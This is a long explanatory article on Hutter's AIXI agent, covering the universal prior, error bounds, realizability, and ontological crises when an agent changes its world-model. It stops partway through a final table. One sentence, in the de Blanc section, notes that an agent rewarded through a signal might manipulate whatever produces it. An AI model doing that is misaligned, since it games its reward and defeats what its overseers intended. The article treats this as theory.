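# AIXI and world-model revision: agents that weigh every computable hypothesis at once

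## What is AIXI?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them by acting and observing what follows, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward over its lifetime. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the definition in 2000. It combines decision theory, which specifies how to act when the probabilities of outcomes are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when they are unknown. The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for Solomonoff's probabilities.

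No computer, however large, can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, so researchers study it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, uses AIXI as an upper bound on how intelligent any machine could become.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, such as moving a limb, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action.

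Rewards can be rare. In a chess example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the agent receives +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing it and 0 at all other times, so it has to work out which moves led to the result. The environment may also react to something the agent did a thousand cycles ago. Many methods of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) assume that the agent's present situation contains everything relevant and that similar situations recur. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) assumes neither and treats the agent's entire history as its situation, so no situation occurs twice.

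AIXI receives its reward through the same channel as its other perceptions, and it has no goal apart from that reward. Hutter expected that humans would eventually act as the environment and want to dictate what counts as good.

If the agent knew the true environment, it could in principle calculate the expected total reward of every policy and follow the best one. Hutter credits this part to standard decision theory. The problem is hard because the agent does not know which environment it is in.

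### Weighing every hypothesis

A Bayesian agent handles ignorance by assigning a probability to each of several hypotheses. For example, if a coin about to be tossed is either fair or two-headed, the agent might start by giving each possibility a probability of one half. It then predicts heads with a probability of 75%, the average of 50% for a fair coin and 100% for a two-headed one, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. If the coin lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises to two thirds, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss rises to five sixths. A single tail would permanently reduce the probability that the coin is two-headed to zero. The weighted average is called a Bayesian mixture, and the hypotheses that start with a probability above zero make up the agent's hypothesis class.

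This leaves open which hypotheses to include and how much probability each should have at the start. Solomonoff answered both questions using a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal one can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines. Once such a machine is fixed as the reference, its programs cover every computable hypothesis about the environment, so the agent can include them all.

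AIXI derives its starting probabilities from the lengths of the programs. A string of a million ones has a short program ("print 1 a million times"), whereas the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, an exact measure of its simplicity. Changing the reference machine changes this length by at most a constant, because one universal machine can run a program that translates for another.

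Under the universal prior, a program of length ℓ starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the chance that fair coin tosses, fed to the reference machine in place of a program, spell out that program. For a 10-bit program, the chance is 1 in 1,024. The probability that the universal prior gives to a sequence is the total chance that the machine's output begins with that sequence when it is fed coin tosses.

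Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the universal prior to two old, conflicting principles. Epicurus held that one should keep every theory that fits the observations, while William of Ockham would keep only the simplest. The universal prior keeps every theory that fits but gives more weight to the simpler ones.

### The equation

AIXI applies this prior to environments that respond to actions. In cycle *k* it takes the action

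$$
a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}
$$

Here *a* is an action, *e* is a percept and *r* is the reward in that percept. The agent's last cycle is *m*, and the subscript 1:*m* marks the series from cycle 1 to cycle *m*. *U* is the universal Turing machine, *q* is a program for it and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

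The last sum runs over programs. For each complete sequence of actions and percepts from cycle 1 to cycle *m*, it adds up the weights, 2^−ℓ(*q*), of all programs *q* that would produce exactly those percepts if they received exactly those actions. The part of the sequence before cycle *k* is the agent's real history, and the rest is a possible future. A program that disagrees with the real history contributes nothing to the sum for any possible future. Learning in AIXI consists only of excluding more programs in this way as the history grows. The remaining programs keep the same weights, but their shares of the total change.

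Each of these programs is deterministic, but together they can represent chance, because a random environment is equivalent to a large collection of deterministic ones. For example, ten coin tosses correspond to 1,024 programs, each containing a different series of results.

The square bracket holds the agent's total reward in an imagined future. To its left, maximisations and sums alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts that the environment might return, and each maximisation picks the agent's best action given everything up to that point. The order must follow time because the agent sees the first percept before it chooses its second action, and can adapt to it. Chess programs search in a similar way, but they assume that the opponent will pick the worst reply for them, while AIXI averages over replies. The "arg max" at the front returns the action with the highest expected total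 reward.

For example, suppose an agent has two buttons and two cycles left, and only two programs fit its history. The first program is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and gives the opposite rewards. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so the agent assigns the first a probability of 80% and the second 20%.

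- If it presses left and receives 1, the second program drops out. The agent presses left again and ends with 2.
- If it presses left and receives 0, the first program drops out. The agent switches to the right button and ends with 1.
- Starting with left is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The same reasoning gives 1.2 for starting with right, so the agent presses left.

A fixed plan to press left twice would be worth only 1.6. The other 0.2 comes from the freedom to react to the first percept, which the alternation in the formula accounts for. The same feature gives AIXI a reason to explore. As Genewein and colleagues point out, an action that reduces uncertainty scores well whenever what it reveals would help earn reward later, so AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity.

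The main choices left to the user of the formula are the reference machine *U* and the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. An agent that looked only one move ahead would play chess very badly, since the reward comes at the end of the game. In the simplest version of AIXI, the horizon is a fixed, very distant final cycle *m*.

### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount an exchange there with John McCarthy, one of the organisers. McCarthy had suggested that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues was a different kind of problem. McCarthy questioned this, asking whether the next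 outputs of a machine that had produced the sequence so far would be a reasonable guess, but they took the discussion no further that summer.

In a report of November 1960, Solomonoff expressed a similar idea numerically. A sequence whose shortest binary description has *n* digits would get probability 2^−*n*. The first version had technical faults. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so if every string counted, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum would be infinite. Later definitions avoid this by treating a program's bits as coin tosses and not counting a program separately if a shorter beginning of it already produces the sequence. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set out several models of prediction, one of which derives prior probabilities from the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. The Russian mathematician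 Andrei Kolmogorov independently developed the underlying measure of complexity, now called Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff later proved that the predictions approach the true probabilities whenever those probabilities are computable.

Solomonoff's predictor takes no actions, and its predictions don't affect what comes next. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter extended Solomonoff's prior to environments that respond to an agent, and used it in place of the true probabilities that decision theory expects. The paper still called the model AIξ and the reward "credit". Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave a full treatment. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, covers the mathematical background and two decades of further results.

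Hutter wanted to define the problem of AI exactly. He argued that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial because the rules of chess define the problem exactly, but that it would not do the same for driving a car or surviving in nature, since nobody has defined those problems exactly. AIXI is his proposed definition, which he describes as closer to a formal definition than to an algorithm. Nobody can run it, because the last sum in the equation covers infinitely many programs, some of which compute forever without producing another percept, and no general method can identify which ones do.

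### An agent that never changes its mind about the world

In work on agents, an "ontology" is the kinds of things and states a model uses to describe the world. One model might describe a kitchen in terms of cups and tables, another in terms of atoms. AIXI has no single ontology. Hutter writes that any ontology "is implicit in these programs", and the mixture can contain both a program about cups and a program about atoms as long as both fit the percepts.

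AIXI is also a Cartesian agent, meaning that it is separate from its environment and connected to it only by actions and percepts. The name refers to Descartes's division between mind and matter. In Hutter's 2003 account, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that exchange messages on shared tapes, and each also has a private work tape. People and physical computers are instead embedded agents, which are part of the environment they reason about. AIXI has no model of itself as an object in the world. According to *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI*, an online introduction, it might therefore drop an anvil on itself.

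People and ordinary machines cannot hold every hypothesis at once, so they work with one or a few models of the world and replace a model when it fails. Rathmanner and Hutter remark that scientific models "are often overturned or revised". Replacing a model can cause problems for an agent whose goal is defined in the old model's terms. For example, eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. An agent trying to store as much caloric as possible would have a problem once it learned that heat is the motion of particles and caloric does not exist.

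AIXI never has to make this kind of replacement. In the two-button example, if pressing left gave a reward of 0, the agent would not need to look for a new theory. It had already given the correct theory a probability of 20%, and that probability would rise to 100%.

Arbital's *AIXI*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory of advanced agents, compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of physics, which is unrealistic but indispensable for understanding more complicated cases. Physicists can later add friction to the sphere. It is less clear that anyone can add world-model revision to AIXI, because AIXI is designed so that it never needs to swap one world-model for another. This leaves open whether AIXI can teach us anything about agents that must revise their world-models.

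## What does AIXI assume about the possible worlds?

AIXI can do without new hypotheses only if a correct one was in its class from the start, so a great deal depends on what the class contains. Its members are the "lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures". Each member, written ν, gives a probability to every possible series of percepts, for every series of actions that the agent might perform. It has to meet three conditions, one for each part of the name:

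- It is chronological, meaning that percepts up to a given cycle do not depend on actions after that cycle. As *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states the condition, two series of actions that agree up to some cycle must lead to the same probabilities up to that cycle.
- It is a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to one or less. In an ordinary probability measure they add up to exactly one.
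- It is lower semicomputable, meaning that some program can output estimates that never fall and that come arbitrarily close to the true probability, without any indication of how close they are.

In symbols, with ν(*e* ‖ *a*) for the probability of the percepts *e* if the agent performs the actions *a*, the semimeasure condition is

$$
\sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1}) \;\le\; \nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})
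$$

The probability that a coin-tossing program eventually prints a 1 is lower semicomputable, which means we can approximate it from below. We run the program on more and more series of tosses, for longer and longer, and add up the probabilities of the series that have led to a 1. This total never falls, but we may not know how much further it will rise. If it is 0.4 after a year, the true probability might be 0.4, or slow computations that have yet to print a 1 might still raise the total to 0.9.

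*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) points out that the weighted sum of deterministic programs in AIXI's equation is also a weighted average of all these hypotheses, each with a weight above zero.

### Why not use computable probabilities?

A simpler class would be the computable probability measures, which are hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one and can be calculated by a program to any precision. However, Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that no program can list them. The list would have to leave out every program that might stop producing percepts, and no algorithm can identify those programs, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

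Allowing semimeasures removes the need to identify which programs might stop producing percepts. Any program that generates percepts, with or without coin tosses, defines a semimeasure. If it might stop, its probabilities add up to less than one.

Another obstacle to a computable mixture is that no computable predictor can cover every computable sequence, as Hutter (2005) proves in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. Given any such predictor, one can build a sequence of bits by running the predictor at each step and writing down the bit to which it gives the lower probability. A program can do this, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above one half, apart from rounding errors. After 20 bits, it has given the sequence a probability of at most about one in a million, even though the sequence was fully determined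 from the start.

AIXI's mixture escapes this construction because no program can calculate its predictions to a known precision. A still larger class would go too far in the other direction. Hutter compares seven classes, and the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest of them that a single predictor can cover while a program can still approximate that predictor at all. (Jürgen Schmidhuber found a larger class, outside the seven, that also works.)

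The enlarged class adds only hypotheses with missing probability to the computable measures. If a lower semicomputable hypothesis about bits has no missing probability, it is already computable. The probability of one ten-bit string, for example, is then one minus the total for the other 1,023, so rising estimates for the others give a falling estimate for this one. With estimates from both sides, a program can calculate the probability to any desired precision.

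### What the missing probability means

Suppose a program tosses a coin, then prints 0 forever if it lands heads and computes forever without printing anything if it lands tails. The first bit is 0 with probability one half and 1 with probability zero, so the two probabilities add up to one half instead of one.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing half as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Adding a constant to every reward normally leaves the best policy unchanged, but here it can change whether the agent seeks or avoids death. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are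 always negative, because 0 is then the best reward available.

In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always brings a reward of 1, while action 2 brings a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies its first reward by 1/2, its second by 1/4, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is then worth 1 in total, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3.

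They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program might stop producing output only because it is a poor predictor. They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that the hypothesis stands for a set of ordinary probability measures, each of which distributes the missing amount differently. For an agent that adds up non-negative rewards, such as AIXI, the death and ignorance interpretations give the same values. The difference matters for agents with other goals, because someone then has to decide how good or bad it is for a history to end.

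A more common remedy rescales the mixture's predictions at every step so that they sum to one. Hutter notes that the result is a true probability measure but is no longer lower semicomputable. A program can still approximate it, but its estimates may now be too high as well as too low.

### A class with three members

An example with three hypotheses about a sequence of bits shows how the mixture learns. Suppose the program for "always 0" is 2 bits long, the program for "alternate 0 and 1, starting with 0" is 3 bits, and the program for "fair coin" is 5 bits. Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32, or 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13 of the total. The data are 0, 1, 1.

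| Data so far | Always 0 | Alternate | Fair coin | Predicted chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.5% | 30.8% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 34% |
| 0, 1 | 0% | 94.1% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Both deterministic hypotheses predicted the first 0 with certainty, so they keep their full weight while the coin's weight halves. The 1 that follows eliminates "always 0" and halves the coin's weight again. Almost all the remaining weight is now on the alternating hypothesis, so the mixture gives another 1 a probability of only 2.9%. When that 1 arrives, it eliminates the alternating hypothesis too. Only the coin remains, because it gave every observed bit a nonzero probability, even though its weight started as the smallest and halved at every step.

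### Dominance and the error bound

The mixture, written ξ, is a sum in which no term is negative. Dropping every term except one can therefore never make it larger:

$$
\xi(x) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x) \;\ge\; w_\mu\,\mu(x)
$$

Here *x* is any series of percepts, μ is any member of the class and *w* is its starting weight. This property is called dominance. For an agent, it holds separately for every series of actions. In the example, the fair coin has a starting weight of 1/13 and gives the data 0, 1, 1 a probability of 1/8, so the mixture must give the data a probability of at least 1/104. It gives exactly 1/104 because the other two hypotheses contribute nothing.

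If μ is the true environment and its probabilities add up to one, dominance limits the mixture's total prediction error.

1. By dominance, the ratio μ(*x*)/ξ(*x*) is at most 1/*w*, where *w* is the starting weight of μ. The natural logarithm of the ratio is therefore at most ln(1/*w*), however long the history grows.
2. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities of its percepts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per cycle.
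3. On average over the histories that μ produces, each cycle's term equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the predicted ones. This is a measure of distance that is never negative. If a percept is a single bit, the relative entropy is at least twice the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities of a 0.

Together, these steps give

$$
\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(\xi_t-\mu_t)^2\big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} \;=\; \tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)
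$$

where ξ with the subscript *t* is the mixture's probability that percept *t* is a 0, μ with the same subscript is the true probability, and 𝔼 is the average over histories. The equality on the right uses the universal prior, which gives μ the weight 2^−*K*(μ), where *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff proved the result for sequences, and Hutter extended it to environments that respond to actions. For percepts with more than two possible values, a similar bound holds with a slightly different measure of distance.

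The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite total, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Each bit of complexity adds about 0.35 to the limit, so the limit is about 35 for a world with a complexity of 100 bits. In such a world, the mixture's predictions will on average be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, however long the history. We can't tell from the bound when those errors will occur.

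In the three-member class, the limit for the fair coin is ½ ln 13, or about 1.28. The actual total, averaged over all sequences a fair coin could produce, is about 0.46.

### When the bound fails

The derivation works only if the true environment has a starting weight above zero. Otherwise 1/*w* is infinite and the limit rules nothing out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this condition a "grain of truth", a term from 1993 work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Others call it realizability.

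Suppose the bits in the example came from a program that repeats 0, 1, 1 forever. None of the three hypotheses describes this program. After the third bit, only the fair coin is left, and the mixture predicts 50% at every later step. A person would spot the pattern after a few repetitions, but the mixture's predictions never improve, because Bayesian updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses already in the mixture.

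A hypothesis can help even if it is only close to the truth. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which develops a scaled-down version of AIXI, gives a more general form of the bound. The mixture's total relative entropy from the truth is at most that of any member of the class, plus the natural logarithm of one over that member's starting weight. If some member predicts almost perfectly, the mixture soon will too. In the 0, 1, 1 example, the best surviving member falls behind the truth by ln 2, or about 0.69, with every bit, so the bound keeps growing and guarantees little. The bound also implies that if a mixture keeps predicting badly, its class contains no good model.

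Even with a grain of truth, the bound covers only the actions the agent takes. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof. They are given as inputs, and the proof compares true and predicted percepts along the resulting history. But to choose as well as an agent that knew the true environment, AIXI would also need accurate predictions for the actions it rejects. An agent that always presses the left button will learn what that button does, but may never correct its false predictions about the other button.

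Martin and colleagues found an example of this. As long as AIXI survives, every percept is evidence for hypotheses in which it survives. Its estimate of the chance that it will die on its actual path therefore approaches zero, whatever the true chance is. But it may keep believing that some action it never takes would kill it, because it could only get evidence against that belief by taking the action.

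### Five assumptions and what they exclude

1. The world is computable. A program must be able to calculate the probability of each possible next percept. This excludes, for example, an environment that reveals, for one program after another, whether that program ever halts. It does not exclude chance. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the assumption as very weak, on the grounds that every known physical system is computable. They add that including uncomputable environments would change nothing, because the universal prior would give them a weight of zero.

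2. The possible actions and percepts form fixed, finite sets. In his 2003 account, Hutter also assumes that rewards are bounded and never negative and that the horizon is finite. An agent that acquires a new sense or a new limb halfway through its life does not fit this description, unless its designer set aside symbols for them at the start. The sets can be enormous, though. Hutter has in mind something like a video camera, with 2^65,536 possible combinations of action and percept and a lifetime of about four billion cycles. Almost none of the combinations would ever occur.

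3. Somebody has chosen a reference machine. This excludes no world, but it determines all the starting weights. If translating programs from one machine to another takes 1,000 extra bits, switching machines can raise the limit on the total squared error by about 350. The limit stays finite, but a bad choice can do serious harm in the meantime, which matters for the claim that AIXI is optimal.

4. Computation is unlimited. This excludes every physical machine, and a good approximation does not automatically come with a similar bound. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) constructs approximations that match the mixture except on a history that the mixture considers very unlikely, where their predictions are badly wrong. On the mixture's own average, the difference is tiny, because the history in question almost never occurs. But if the true environment happens to produce that history,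 the approximation meets every one of its flaws. Its total squared error can then grow exponentially with the complexity of the environment, whereas the exact mixture's limit grows only in proportion to it.

5. The true hypothesis is already in the class. For AIXI, this follows from the assumption of a computable world, because the class contains every computable environment. It nevertheless excludes worlds that contain another AIXI, since AIXI's own rule for choosing actions is harder to compute than anything in its class, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. For an agent with a smaller class, the assumption is separate and much stronger. Rathmanner and Hutter advise choosing the smallest class that contains the truth, because every unnecessary hypothesis takes weight away from the others. That is hard advice to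 follow for an agent that does not know what the truth looks like.

AIXI does not assume that the present situation contains everything relevant (the Markov property) or that the rules stay the same over time (stationarity). Its predictions also do not depend on ergodicity, which roughly means that long-run averages come out the same wherever one starts. Meulemans and colleagues stress that Bayesian predictions converge without these assumptions, even when the future differs from the past.

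This is possible because each hypothesis covers the agent's whole life. "0 for the first thousand steps, then 1" is a single program, somewhat longer than "always 0". The two make identical predictions for a thousand steps, and the shorter one keeps more weight. At step 1,001, "always 0" is ruled out. The mixture makes a large error at that step, which the bound already allows for, and then predicts using a hypothesis that has been in the mixture from the start.

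## Why does AIXI never have to replace its world-model, when other agents do?

An agent with fewer hypotheses than AIXI may discover that all of them are wrong. It then needs a better model of the world. If its goal refers to things in the old model, it also needs to work out what the goal means in the new one.

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies how to carry an agent's goal over to a new world-model. Its example is an agent that knows classical physics and tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent can judge a state of the world by how the atoms in that region move in its model. If the agent switches to a quantum model, its predictions improve. But atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined in quantum physics, and the new model may not include them at all,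 so the agent can no longer tell which states of the world are good.

De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has changed its ontology, and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. It cannot plan until it resolves the crisis. A designer could prevent such crises by never letting the agent change its ontology, but de Blanc notes that such an agent would not be very powerful. Another option is to define the goal in terms of percepts, as Hutter did for AIXI. De Blanc finds that unsatisfactory too, because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. The agent might also manipulate whatever produces the signal.

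### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc instead proposes translating the goal. He considers simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the state the model moves to. The old and new models have the same actions and observations but different states.

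The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state *s*, it gives the probability φ(*o* | *s*) that *s* corresponds to the old state *o*. If *U*₀ is the value that the original goal gives to each old state, the value of a new state is the average

$$
U_1(s) \;=\; \sum_{o} \varphi(o \mid s)\,U_0(o)
$$

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction and looks for the pair of maps that best let each model simulate the other. One can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the result will be close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold for observations, and for simulating the old model with the new one. De Blanc measures each mismatch by relative entropy, adds them up, and has a program search for the maps with the smallest total. The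 search uses only how the states behave and ignores their labels.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map that the program found in ten runs was:

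| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Value under the translated goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The result is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from minimising the mismatch between the models, not from a designer's decision.

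De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the two ends, but the middle place of the new corridor maps back to itself only 28% of the time, because the old corridor has no middle place.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to one class of models, and the computation becomes intractable when they are large. Even in the corridor, the search sometimes stopped at a map that wasn't the best. In the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", given how many hard philosophical problems are involved. Another saw no reason for choosing relative entropy, which changes if you swap the two distributions being compared.

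Adding a place to a corridor is also an easy kind of revision, because everything in the old model has a close counterpart in the new one. In a philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that keeping a goal intact through a change of model is several problems of varying difficulty. Sometimes the thing the agent was looking for turns out not to exist, as when its goal is to find someone's sister and the person has no sister. De Blanc's map would still produce a translation, because it has to match every new state to some mixture of old ones. A large remaining mismatch might be a warning sign, but it would not show what the agent should do instead.

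### Hypotheses that nobody had thought of

De Blanc takes the new model as given. Philosophers of science have examined an earlier step, which is how much an agent should believe a new theory when it first comes up. An agent can use Bayes' rule to change the probabilities of hypotheses it already has, but the rule does not determine what probability to give a hypothesis that nobody had thought of. The philosopher John Earman discussed this "problem of new theories" in a 1992 book on Bayesian reasoning.

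Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate it with a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She has two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen is careful and 1 in 3,125 if it is careless. If she initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule now makes the careless kitchen more than three million times as probable as the careful one. She is then almost certain that the kitchen is careless, even though her results were very unlikely under that hypothesis too.

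Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. This seems a much better explanation, but she had not given it a probability, so Bayes' rule has nothing to update. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) explain in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a standard Bayesian agent in effect gives such a hypothesis a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

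The philosopher Abner Shimony had earlier proposed including a "catch-all" hypothesis, meaning "none of the above". When someone thinks of a new theory, the agent moves some of the catch-all's probability to it. Earman objected that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares, until a new one had hardly any probability. He also objected that some scientific revolutions change the whole space of possibilities, rather than picking out a possibility that was already there.

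Wenmackers and Romeijn respond to the first objection by giving the catch-all no definite probability, so that it cannot run out. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones and judges the new one on all the evidence collected so far. If the inspector gives her three hypotheses equal starting probabilities, the evidence makes contaminated strips 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. The drawback is that she can only compare her hypotheses with each other, and can't say how probable any of them is overall.

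Sterkenburg and de Heide found another drawback. Suppose a biased coin produces a 1 nine times out of ten, and the agent already has this hypothesis. Other people keep proposing new hypotheses, each predicting with certainty that the next bit will be a 0. If the agent gives each new hypothesis a probability of just over 10%, its estimated chance of a 0 keeps jumping to about 19% and never settles at the true 10%, even if all its remaining belief is in the true hypothesis.

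Counting old evidence makes this easier to bring about, because anyone who has seen the data can write a hypothesis that fits it perfectly. After ten typical tosses of this coin, such a hypothesis needs a starting probability of only 1 in 200 to end up above 10%.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the method by limiting the total probability available to new hypotheses and giving them no credit for data collected before they were proposed. The agent's predictions then converge on the truth once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. But the food inspector could no longer count her five positive tests as evidence that the strips were contaminated, and would have to collect new evidence.

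### Three reasons AIXI escapes

AIXI needs neither a map between models nor a rule for admitting new hypotheses. Three separate features of its definition are responsible.

**AIXI's mixture already contains every computable rival hypothesis.** If a program can describe the behaviour of contaminated test strips, AIXI gave that program some weight before the first dish arrived. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers whether an observation that everyone already knew can support a new theory. His example is Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew about the shift long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. In Hutter's framework, a theory's starting weight depends only on its complexity, not on whether anyone has made the observation or thought of the theory, so an old observation counts as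 evidence in the same way a new one would.

AIXI can handle an endless stream of new hypotheses because it assigns every hypothesis a starting weight before any data come in, and these weights add up to at most one. A hypothesis written to fit the data has to contain the data in some form, so if the data are complex, its program is long and its starting weight is small.

**AIXI's goal is defined on percepts.** Suppose an engineer gives AIXI a reward of 1 whenever a thermometer reads 20 degrees. A program based on classical physics and one based on quantum physics may have nothing in common internally, but both have to output a reward in every cycle. AIXI averages these rewards, so it doesn't need to find "temperature" in either program. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as the environment's behavior. Each hypothesis therefore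 specifies what the agent will be rewarded for.

Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI that can pursue many goals other than a sum of rewards, as long as each goal assigns a value to every history of actions and percepts. The percepts don't have to include rewards. The value has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to it. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent should eventually take a certain action, but waiting one more step is always better. These goals still refer only to actions and percepts, whose possible values never change, so the goals need no translation.

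*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. This rule already determines what AIXI will do in any future. AIXI behaves differently after a surprising experiment because the rule is applied to a longer history, but the rule stays the same. An agent that replaces one model with another changes its own program, and AIXI has no operation that does this.

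The same paper introduces AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment and instead uses a mixture of hypotheses about how much reward it will receive. Like AIXI, it learns by reweighting hypotheses it had from the start, so an agent can avoid revision in this way without having a world-model.

An agent could have some of these features without the others. If de Blanc's agent had a goal defined on percepts, it would still have to find a new model when the old one failed, but its goal would survive the change. De Blanc also suggests that a practical agent might have a probability distribution over many ontologies, with its goal translated into all of them before it is switched on. That agent would have the rival models from the start but would still need the maps that translate its goal. An AIXI-like agent that wanted to maximise the number of diamonds in the world would have the same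 difficulty, since it would have to identify the diamonds in each of its programs. An agent with AIXI's mixture and goal that could also edit its own code would have to predict what its edited self would do.

### A scientific revolution as arithmetic

Salmon (1990) argues in *The Appraisal of Theories* that statistical inference can help explain how scientific theories change. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* had rejected the usual distinction between how scientists come up with a theory and how they justify it. For AIXI the distinction is absolute, because it never comes up with theories. It starts with every computable hypothesis, so a scientific revolution consists entirely of changes in their weights.

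Suppose an old theory and a new one explain all past observations equally well, but the new theory's program is 30 bits longer. The new theory then starts at odds of 1 to 2^30, or about one to a billion. Scientists now carry out a series of experiments. Each has ten possible outcomes, which are equally likely according to the old theory. The new theory gives a probability of 80% to one of them, and that outcome occurs every time. Each experiment therefore favours the new theory by a factor of eight. After *n* experiments, the odds are

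$$
\frac{P(\text{new}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{old}\mid\text{data})} \;=\; 2^{-30}\times 8^{n} \;=\; 2^{\,3n-30}
$$

| Experiments so far | Odds, new to old | Probability of the new theory | Predicted chance of the same outcome next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,073,741,824 | about 1 in a billion | 10.0% |
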